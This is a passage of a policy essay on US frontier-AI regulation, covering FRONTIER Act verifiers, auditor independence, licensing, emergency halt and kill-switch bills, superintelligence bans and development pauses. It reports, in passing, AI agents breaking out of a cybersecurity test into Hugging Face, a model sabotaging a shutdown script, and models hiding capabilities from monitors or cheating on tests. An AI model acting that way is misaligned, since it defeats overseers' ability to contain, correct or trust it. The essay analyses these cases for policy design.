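There is still a good case for requiring disclosure first, because legislators do not know which precautions work and may not be able to specify a good test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, points out that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. If a legislature wrote today's tests into a statute, companies might have to keep running them long after models had learned to recognise them.

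Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies, as Stelling and colleagues did. California forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that claims to run tests it does not run is therefore taking a legal risk.

Disclosure works best when the people who read it can protect themselves. A bank that learns its software supplier has poor security can find another supplier, but people downwind of a biological attack have no such option, so disclosure helps them only if a government acts on it. The federal bill goes further than the states by giving a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to set minimum requirements for every framework. The effect would depend on how strict those requirements were.

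### Licensed verifiers

An ordinary audit checks whether a company has followed its framework, so a company with a useless framework can pass. The FRONTIER Act would therefore make the very largest developers hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) as well, to judge whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough.

The Under Secretary would license these organisations. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the tests, measurements and methods it will use. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the organisation departed seriously from its plan, if new technology made its methods obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. In that last case, the organisation could keep its licence by showing that it had found the fault and that the developer had failed to act.

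A developer would have to give its verifier whatever access to staff, systems and unredacted records the work reasonably required. The developer could impose security rules to protect its secrets, but the verifier would have to describe any serious limit on its access. The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not have unfavorable findings removed first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the fixes were adequate. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order.

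King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it does not write technical standards into law. Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification, likewise thinks competing verifiers will improve their methods faster than Congress could amend a statute. That seems right, provided whoever chooses the verifiers is competent.

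*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill never mentions CAISI, the Commerce Department's existing centre for testing AI, which has lost senior staff. It doubts that a new office in the same department would do better. The office's performance matters especially because developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client, so the duty would never begin if the office never licensed one.

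The bill also contains no protections for whistleblowers, although the sponsors' June draft did. Employees, like other members of the public, could report incidents to the Under Secretary in confidence, so Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* slightly overstates the problem when it says the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. But nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing employees for reporting, as *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong essay, points out.

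All of this describes the July text. On 19 November, Representative Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A company might then have to satisfy both a federal verifier and a stricter state auditor. Ten days later Trahan had not released the full text, so it was impossible to check how her revisions would affect the verifiers.

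### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

A verifier under the July bill would have to decide whether a developer's precautions are "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. In the simplest terms, the model passes if

*B* > *p* × *L*

where *B* is the expected benefit, *p* is the chance of a catastrophe after the precautions and *L* is the loss.

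This question is sensible and much less demanding than the standard in FLI's open letter, "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Drug regulators ask a similar question about new medicines, but they have trial data on patients who took the drug and patients who did not. A verifier has no such data for either side of the comparison.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model will produce $200 billion of benefits but might cause a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 0.2%. A verifier who puts the chance at 0.1% would approve the developer's precautions, and one who puts it at 0.5% would reject them. No existing test could show which verifier was right, and experts on AI risk disagree by far more than these two do.

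The benefits are almost as hard to estimate. The bill does not specify whose benefits count, or what the verifier should compare them with. If a rival already sells a model that is nearly as good, customers would get most of the $200 billion without the new model, which might add only $10 billion. The chance of catastrophe would then have to be below 0.01%. Most of the information about future benefits will come from the developer, which is not neutral.

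A more useful model is also allowed to be more dangerous. If the benefits doubled to $400 billion, the model could pass with an almost 0.4% chance of catastrophe. People accept this trade-off with medicines, where the patient gets both the benefit and the risk. With AI, the developer and its customers would get much of the benefit, but a catastrophe could harm anyone.

Because the test compares totals, a developer can also pass while neglecting a cheap precaution. At a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the expected loss is $100 billion, and the model passes comfortably. A $1 billion precaution that halved the chance would reduce the expected loss by $50 billion, but the developer could pass without it.

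A better standard, and one that is easier to apply, would require every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The two verifiers who disagreed about the model would agree that the developer should take the $1 billion precaution, because it is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.002%. The Under Secretary could perhaps get some of this effect by setting strict minimum requirements for frameworks, but changing the definition would be simpler.

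### Who pays the auditor

Under SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act, a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Both forbid the auditor from having a financial interest in the company, and the federal bill adds that payment for the compliance audit may not depend on the results. These rules prevent the most obvious bribes, but a company can still switch to a more lenient auditor the next year.

There is good evidence that auditors' independence matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Auditors chosen and paid by the plants systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was typically higher. For another group of plants, the researchers had auditors assigned at random and paid from a central pool, and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors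 reported much more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

AI companies may be harder to audit than factories. An inspector can check a factory's emissions by putting a second instrument in the chimney, but two competent people could examine the same model and honestly disagree about how dangerous it is. That makes a lenient audit harder to detect, so it matters more who pays the auditor. There would also be very few companies to audit, and an auditor with five clients would lose a fifth of its business by offending one of them.

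The federal bill has some safeguards against this. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to check an earlier one's findings, like the repeated measurements in Gujarat, and a verifier that approved unsafe models could lose its licence. Congress's auditors would also report each year on whether verifiers were independent. But a licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone who was seriously injured, or the representative of someone who died, could prove wilful misconduct. Some immunity is probably necessary, since nobody could insure a small testing firm against trillions of dollars of damage, but a careless verifier would risk only its licence.

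California legislators have proposed other ways to organise the audit market. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies chosen by the attorney general certify AI models, and would have given the developers of certified models a defence in injury lawsuits. That defence would give developers more reason to seek a lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct, which would be useful but would not change who pays the auditor.

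The simplest improvement would be to copy the experiment by having the government assign auditors from a list and pay them out of a fee on developers. Developers would still fund the audits but could no longer choose the auditors. Having officials do the testing would remove the conflict of interest entirely. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But officials can also be lenient, especially when the president wants the industry to move faster.

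Despite these faults, audits are one of the few ideas that both sides like. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that disclosure and third-party auditing already had support from large developers and safety advocates. The developers may support audits because they expect lenient ones.

### What compliance costs

The disclosure duties probably cost little for the companies that bear most of them. These companies already write frameworks and system cards, and California accepts a system card as the transparency report. Most of the additional work is keeping records, meeting deadlines and having lawyers check the wording.

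Audits are a new expense. If one cost $10 million, it would take 0.05% of the revenue of the company with $20 billion a year, but 2% for a company just above the state laws' $500 million threshold. Illinois could reduce the burden on the smaller company by letting auditors do less work where a company has only one model. The indirect costs may be larger, particularly if explaining safety problems to auditors takes engineers away from fixing them.

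Industry groups quote much bigger numbers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which the association's economist attributes to faster AI adoption. It also reports that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, in a year when states enacted 131 of them. It is therefore almost no guide to what it costs a few very rich companies to publish a framework and hire an auditor.

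## Powers to license, stop or ban advanced systems

A company can publish an honest framework, pass its audit and still release a model that its own report describes as dangerous. To prevent this, a government needs the power to refuse permission in advance, halt a model already in use, or ban a class of systems. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The US Congress is still debating whether to create such powers and who should hold them.

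### How regulators license reactors and drugs

Licensing reverses the usual burden of proof. Normally the state has to show that a product is dangerous before taking it off the market, but an applicant for a licence has to show that the product is safe enough before selling it.

In the United States, a company needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it builds a reactor and again before it loads the fuel. Engineers estimate the chance of serious core damage by combining failure rates for pumps, valves and power supplies, and a common benchmark is less than one in 10,000 per reactor per year. Licensing can be slow. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied to build two reactors in 2008, got their licence in 2012 and brought the first into commercial operation in 2023, though construction problems caused much of the later delay.

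Drug licensing works in stages. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has 30 days to object before a company first gives a new drug to people. The company then tests it on larger and larger groups. To sell the drug, the company has to provide substantial evidence that it works and show that it is safe for its intended use. The final review usually takes ten months to a year.

The effect of a licensing power also depends on what happens if the agency does nothing. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market in 1960 and 1961 by repeatedly asking for more data. After the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, Congress barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA had approved it.

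OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law is weaker than even the 1938 system. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the testing requirement would have little effect unless the centre had enough staff to meet its deadlines.

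### Licensing frontier models

The influential paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and that its abilities can spread quickly. Its contributors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper proposes safety standards and a duty to register and report, and discusses licensing as one way to enforce the standards.

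Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in that a few companies run very expensive projects, an accident could hurt people who never agreed to the risk, and some mistakes cannot be reversed. But regulators can judge a reactor's safety from failure rates that engineers can measure, and a drug's safety from trials with patients like those who will take it. AI has no comparable test, so an agency would have little basis for approving some models and refusing others.

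Congress could fund better tests before requiring AI systems to pass them. The Office of Sen. Blackburn describes a proposed Energy Department programme that would evaluate advanced systems and collect data on how likely they are to cause incidents such as loss of control.

Models also have too many uses for an agency to examine each one. Drug regulation weakens this objection, because American doctors can legally prescribe an approved drug for conditions the FDA never considered. But these doctors are trained and answer for the results, while a model's user may be a criminal.

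A bigger difference between reactors and AI models is that models can be copied. A regulator can shut down a reactor by revoking its licence, but revoking a model's licence does nothing about copies that thieves or the public already have. A licence for release also would not have covered the agents involved in the break-in at Hugging Face, because they were running in OpenAI's own test. A licence for training would apply early enough, but the regulator would have to decide before anyone could test what the model can do.

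One possible compromise is a staged system like the FDA's. A developer could get permission to train a model if its security was good enough, to use the model internally in limited ways after early tests, and to release it after further tests. Each decision would use the evidence available at the time. But the agency would have to make three decisions about every model, which would make delay a more serious problem.

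AI systems improve much faster than drugs. If the length of the tasks the best models can complete keeps doubling about every four months, it will grow nearly sixfold during a ten-month review. A model could be obsolete by the time it was licensed, and hospitals and network defenders would have had to manage without it in the meantime. Officials also have a reason to be slow, because the public blames them more for approving a harmful product than for delaying a useful one.

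Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, replied to Anderljung and colleagues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that strict licensing would concentrate power in the companies and governments with access to the best models. He also argued that wide access would let more people find faults and build defences. Critics also suspected the large companies' motives. In May 2023 Sam Altman had asked Congress to create an agency that would license the most capable models, and OpenAI could afford the lawyers and test engineers that a small rival could not.

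The conflict over licensing is sharpest for open models. An agency may reasonably require a developer to be able to fix or withdraw its model, but a developer cannot recall a model that anyone can download, so this requirement would amount to a ban on open models. A ban might be justified for a model that gives real help with making a virus, but it would be hard to defend for one that merely crosses a compute threshold. Regulators therefore most need a good test of capability when licensing open models, because the restrictions on people would be greatest there.

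### California's SB 1047

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that fell between licensing and disclosure. Senator Scott Wiener had introduced it that February. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, but they would not have needed anyone's approval. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

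Before training a model, developers would also have needed the ability to fully shut down the training run and every copy under their control. An early version of this requirement worried developers of open models because it seemed to make them responsible for copies they could not reach. Limiting it to copies the developer controlled met that objection, but left no way to stop a dangerous model once somebody else had downloaded it.

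OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported it. After winning several amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on more evidence.

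Newsom was right about specialised models, but that is a reason to cover more systems. His point about high-risk settings is reasonable for AI that screens patients or job applicants. Regulating only those settings would not have helped with the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test with no customers. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the shutdown duty and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Wiener has since won a seat in Congress, where, according to Crowell & Moring, he wants independently verified safety standards and fines for breaking them.

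### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The U.S. House of Representatives bill known as the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The July text sets out these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
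2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. Before then, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding with facts and reasons.
4. The final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly, for up to 90 days at a time, but must make a new finding each time.

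The timetable is tight for the government too. If the developer requests a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, only five days remain to issue a final order. The Secretary cannot issue another provisional order unless the facts are materially different.

A developer that violates an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day. The company in the earlier example, with $20 billion in annual revenue, takes in about $55 million a day, so it might prefer to pay a single $10 million fine rather than comply. Wilful violations also carry up to ten years in prison, which executives are less likely to ignore.

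The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. The court can overturn the order if it is "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful, which is hard to prove. Except for constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until it is followed by a final one. A company could therefore lose 45 days of sales, worth about $2.5 billion if all its revenue came from the model, without a judge considering the evidence. The hearing is only a partial safeguard, because the Secretary can choose the officer who conducts it.

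This power is broad, but the Secretary never has to use it. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", which, read literally, might include a risk that exists today even if the harm is years away. A court would probably read "imminent" more narrowly, but a hostile Secretary could do a lot of damage to a company before a court ruled. A Secretary who thinks AI takeover is a hoax, meanwhile, could ignore a verifier's warning.

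Orders would cover modified versions of a model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not evade an order through distillation. But they would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes this section as the only way any federal actor, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from improvised orders, but if the Commerce Department failed to act, no other agency could step in on those grounds.

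### Anthropic's draft and the AI Kill Switch Act

Anthropic has shared with members of Congress a draft bill that would have a judge decide whether to halt a model. According to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the halt, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. A halt would require a danger from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

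The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican), would require large developers to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to take these steps after an incident.

| Proposal | Who decides | Required showing | Developer's challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
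| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Hearing on the provisional order, court after the final one |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge | Foreseeable, near-term risk on a similar scale | In court, where the government has to ask for the halt |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident that has already happened | Request to reconsider within 48 hours, court petition within 60 days |

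Anthropic would be subject to its own draft, so it has an interest in making a shutdown difficult. But a government could threaten to suspend a company's main product because its chief executive had criticised the president, and requiring a judge's approval would make that much harder. Approval need not take long, because American judges can issue temporary orders within hours in other emergencies. A sensible combination would let the Secretary halt a model for a few days and require a judge's approval to extend the halt.

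*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) says the order applies to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because it requires that an incident has already occurred. One kind of incident is unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage, a much lower threshold than the FRONTIER Act's. Sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding a capability from monitors also counts, even if nobody is hurt.

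A "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, also triggers the Secretary's powers. An agent that cheats on a customer's software test might meet that definition. The Secretary's response has to be proportionate, so a shutdown for cheating is unlikely, but such a broad trigger leaves a lot to the Secretary's judgment.

It is less clear whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The bill excludes conduct during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were in a cybersecurity test. Lawyers could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the test environment, but the bill should make this explicit, because several of the year's worst incidents began in tests. The bill also covers only companies that offer their system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so a laboratory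 could avoid it by not offering its most dangerous model to anyone else.

Suddenly shutting down a model that hospitals and payment systems depend on could also hurt people within hours. The bill directs officials to consider gentler measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version, which would often be enough. But an order has no expiry date, so an official can keep a model offline without taking further action. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official would have to justify the order again every 90 days.

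### Banning superintelligence

Unlike an emergency order against one company's model, a ban applies to systems nobody has built yet. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

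People who break the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, though it would struggle to prove that no copy remained.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary published on 3 September, defined the systems it covered to include any that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is close to the 2023 letter's "human-competitive at general tasks", and it arguably describes the best models already on sale. By 23 September, the definition had changed to require that a system *exceed* human performance across *most* domains,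 according to *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Orlando Advocate's reprint of the sponsors' announcement. Both versions also include any system capable of disempowering humanity.

Crowell & Moring list more specific criteria in the bill, including the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation and keep operating when people try to shut it down. Current models meet some of these criteria better than others:

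| Criterion | Current models |
|---|---|
| Match people across a broad range of tasks (3 September) | Arguably yes, for self-contained digital work |
| Exceed people across most domains (23 September) | Probably not, given their unreliability and poor judgment |
| Speed up AI research | Probably, as METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests |
| Enter secured systems without authorisation | Yes, as at Hugging Face |
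| Keep operating when people try to shut them down | Only in limited tests |
| Disempower humanity | No evidence that they can |

In 2025 tests by Palisade Research, an OpenAI model sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. That is much easier than surviving a company's attempt to cut the power to its own servers.

If any one of these abilities were enough to trigger the ban, the bill would ban products that millions of people already use. If a system had to have all of them, the bill would probably ban nothing today, and might apply only after a system had become impossible to stop. A better definition would combine a few abilities that are dangerous together, such as doing AI research without people and resisting shutdown. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, another Senate bill, includes long-term autonomous operation in its definition of superintelligence, according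 to Congress Docket, an unofficial website.

Even with a good definition, a developer could break the law by accident, because it can test a model only after training it. This may be why the sponsors paired the ban with a pause, which stops companies before they train a model that turns out to be illegal.

### The case for a pause

The simplest argument for a pause is that AI improves faster than governments can write laws. Irreplaceable, a campaign group modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, wants to halt all frontier AI development. Its director told AP in December that a halt would give Congress time to write good legislation.

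Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. If AI development were paused until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issued its rules, and the department worked at the same speed, the pause would last about two and a half years. A president who disliked the law could extend the pause by refusing to staff the department.

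The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has proposed a more detailed approach. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options that the government could adopt on its own:

- a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers
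- a minimum share of computing for customers, such as 70%, and another for safety research, such as 25%
- a rule that companies may use AI for AI research only if the model finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months
- a limit on the risk each company may create, as judged by outside assessors

The second option would leave about 5% of computing power for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the results and code produced with the computing power set aside for safety. A company that secretly used that power to improve its models would be giving its rivals the improvements. But companies might then keep their best methods out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful.

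The AI Futures Project thinks the fourth option would be best if regulators could do it well. Its example allows each company about a 1% chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. Three companies that each ran this risk for 18 months would together have about a 42% chance of causing one. The group accepts that the limit is enormously high, but proposes it because it assumes that racing would carry a 75% chance of takeover. Someone who rejects that assumption would find the limit absurd. The first two options are much easier to enforce because they do not require anyone to estimate the risk.

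### The costs of a pause

Companies could keep buying chips during a pause. If their computing power doubled every year, after two years they could start a training run four times as large as any they had tested. The AI Futures Project calls such unused capacity "dry tinder". Requiring companies to use the chips to serve customers would not remove the problem, because they could switch them to training on the day the pause ended. A long pause would discourage investors from paying for new chips, so the stockpile might be smaller than in this example. A law could reduce the danger further by allowing training runs to grow only in steps, with tests between them.

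Algorithms could improve too. In an older projection, the Washington think tank CNAS estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $63 million in two years. A pause on frontier research would slow this decline, but any further fall in cost would increase the number of companies able to break the rules.

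Rivals abroad are a more immediate problem. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers are four to eight months behind American ones and would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current gap because much of their progress comes from copying American methods and learning from American models' outputs. Stronger security could preserve more of the lead than racing does, because being first to build a model helps little if a rival can steal it. These are rough estimates by people who favour slowing down, but even by their figures a pause of two and a half years would outlast the American lead. A pause longer than the lead would need an agreement that other countries could verify.

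During a pause, people would also go without the benefits of better models, though they could keep using existing ones. Suppose the next generation would save a million lives a year through new medicines. A one-year delay would mean a million more deaths, or one in 8,000 of the world's population. The pause would save lives on balance if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than one in 8,000, but nobody has shown that it would cut the chance by even that much. If companies spent the year stockpiling chips and Congress passed no legislation, the pause could leave everyone worse off.

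The time gained by a pause is also more useful at some points than at others. Researchers can learn more about controlling dangerous systems if they have fairly capable ones to study, so a pause that starts too early may waste time they will need later. The AI Futures Project is confident that slowing development aggressively would be worthwhile once companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its staff's median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to slow down aggressively now, but all favour a moderate trial so that officials can learn how to do it. Although they are more worried about AI than most people, they are more cautious about slowing it than Sanders, who wants an immediate pause.

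Ending a pause requires someone to decide that it is safe to continue. A March draft bill from the Office of Sen. Sanders (2026), which would halt AI data centre construction, quotes a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe. Experts who still disagree about the basic risk after months of debate may never agree, so a temporary prohibition on those terms could become permanent.

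The United States began a comparable pause in October 2014, when it stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. It resumed funding in December 2017, after writing a process for reviewing such experiments. That pause lasted more than three years, but it affected only a few laboratories and no large industry was losing money. An AI pause would face much stronger pressure to end early. If it expired on a fixed date unless Congress voted to extend it, supporters would at least have to show what they had done with the time.

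## State, national and international authority

In the United States, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, so Congress can decide how much AI regulation to leave to the states. This override is called preemption. If a federal rule is a ceiling, states may not go further. For example, they may not set their own radiation safety standards for nuclear reactors. If the rule is a floor, states may go further, as many do by setting a minimum wage above the federal $7.25 an hour.

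### A stricter audit rule under each version

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The July summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the kind of law the clause targets, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws.

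States would keep their generally applicable laws, such as negligence law. They would also keep their rules on how businesses use AI, on protecting minors and on what state agencies buy. State attorneys general could opt in to enforcing the federal duties, which would be useful if federal officials were reluctant to enforce them.

Representative Trahan's revision of 19 November would make the federal law a minimum standard instead of a maximum. State laws more protective than the federal one would survive, and weaker ones would be preempted. The table compares the bill's yearly audit, by an auditor the company chooses, with three versions of a hypothetical state rule under which the state assigns the auditor.

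| State rule | July ceiling | November floor |
|---|---|---|
| State assigns the auditor, two audits a year | Void | Stands |
| Company chooses the auditor, one audit every two years | Void | Gives way to the federal rule |
| State assigns the auditor, one audit every two years | Void | Unclear |

The third rule is stricter about auditors' independence but laxer about how often audits happen. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether such a law is "more protective". A court could compare the two laws as a whole or clause by clause, and the two methods might give different answers. Congress would do better to write the clause-by-clause test into the statute, so that the state's auditor could do the yearly federal audit.

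The ceiling could also leave some companies with no audit requirement. A developer might have had revenue of $600 million last year and spent $800 million on AI over three years. Illinois would require an audit because the company's revenue exceeds $500 million, but the federal bill would not, because the company's AI spending is below $1 billion. Under the July text, Illinois could no longer require the audit, and no federal requirement would replace it.

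### The dispute since 2025

Republicans in Congress first tried to stop state regulation without replacing it. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it.

President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that an order alone can't do this. The task force must persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, and Congress has passed no general AI statute.

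Pressure can lead a state to weaken its AI law without a court ruling, though. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker one before any judge had ruled.

In Utah, the administration opposed an AI bill before it could become law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the state senate's Republican majority leader that it considered HB 286 "an unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. Voters may have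 had other reasons for choosing him, but opposing the White House on AI evidently did not stop him from winning. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

On 20 March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes a framework that would override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States would keep their zoning powers and their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers. The framework also opposes creating a new federal body to write rules for AI in general.

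The first version of the Obernolte–Trahan bill, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, followed in June. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that these laws included a California requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the preemption. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption so sweeping that it would do more harm than good (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). The July bill would preempt a narrower range of state laws.

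Anthropic's position also shifted. In June it said that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", but the draft bill it circulated in October would preempt certain state laws. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* calls this a contradiction, though the two positions are consistent if the draft counts as a strong federal law. Bullock thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act but more than other leading AI companies had offered.

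### What the new Congress could pass

In the elections of 3 November 2026, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They also took full control of six more state governments, so states may legislate faster.

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, announced an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner has a separate proposal with the same name, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead testing of AI models.

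Any bill would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. If every member voted and every Democrat supported the bill, an override would still require 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The 99 to 1 vote shows that Republicans will sometimes defend state AI laws, but removing a clause from a budget bill is much easier for them than defying their own president.

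The obvious bargain is for the White House to get preemption and Democrats to get binding safety rules, which is roughly what the July bill offered. A federal floor would give the industry much less, because companies would still have to follow the strictest state's law, so it may make a veto more likely. If Congress passes nothing, the laws in California, New York and Illinois remain in force and other states can add their own, so supporters of regulation need a deal less than they would if the states had done nothing.

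In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the threat of a veto could push Congress away from heavy-handed rules and towards light regulation that deals with the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. The threat could produce a modest disclosure law, or no law at all. At a debate on 1 December, Butler did not expect the president to sign a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass one.

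### One national market or several experiments

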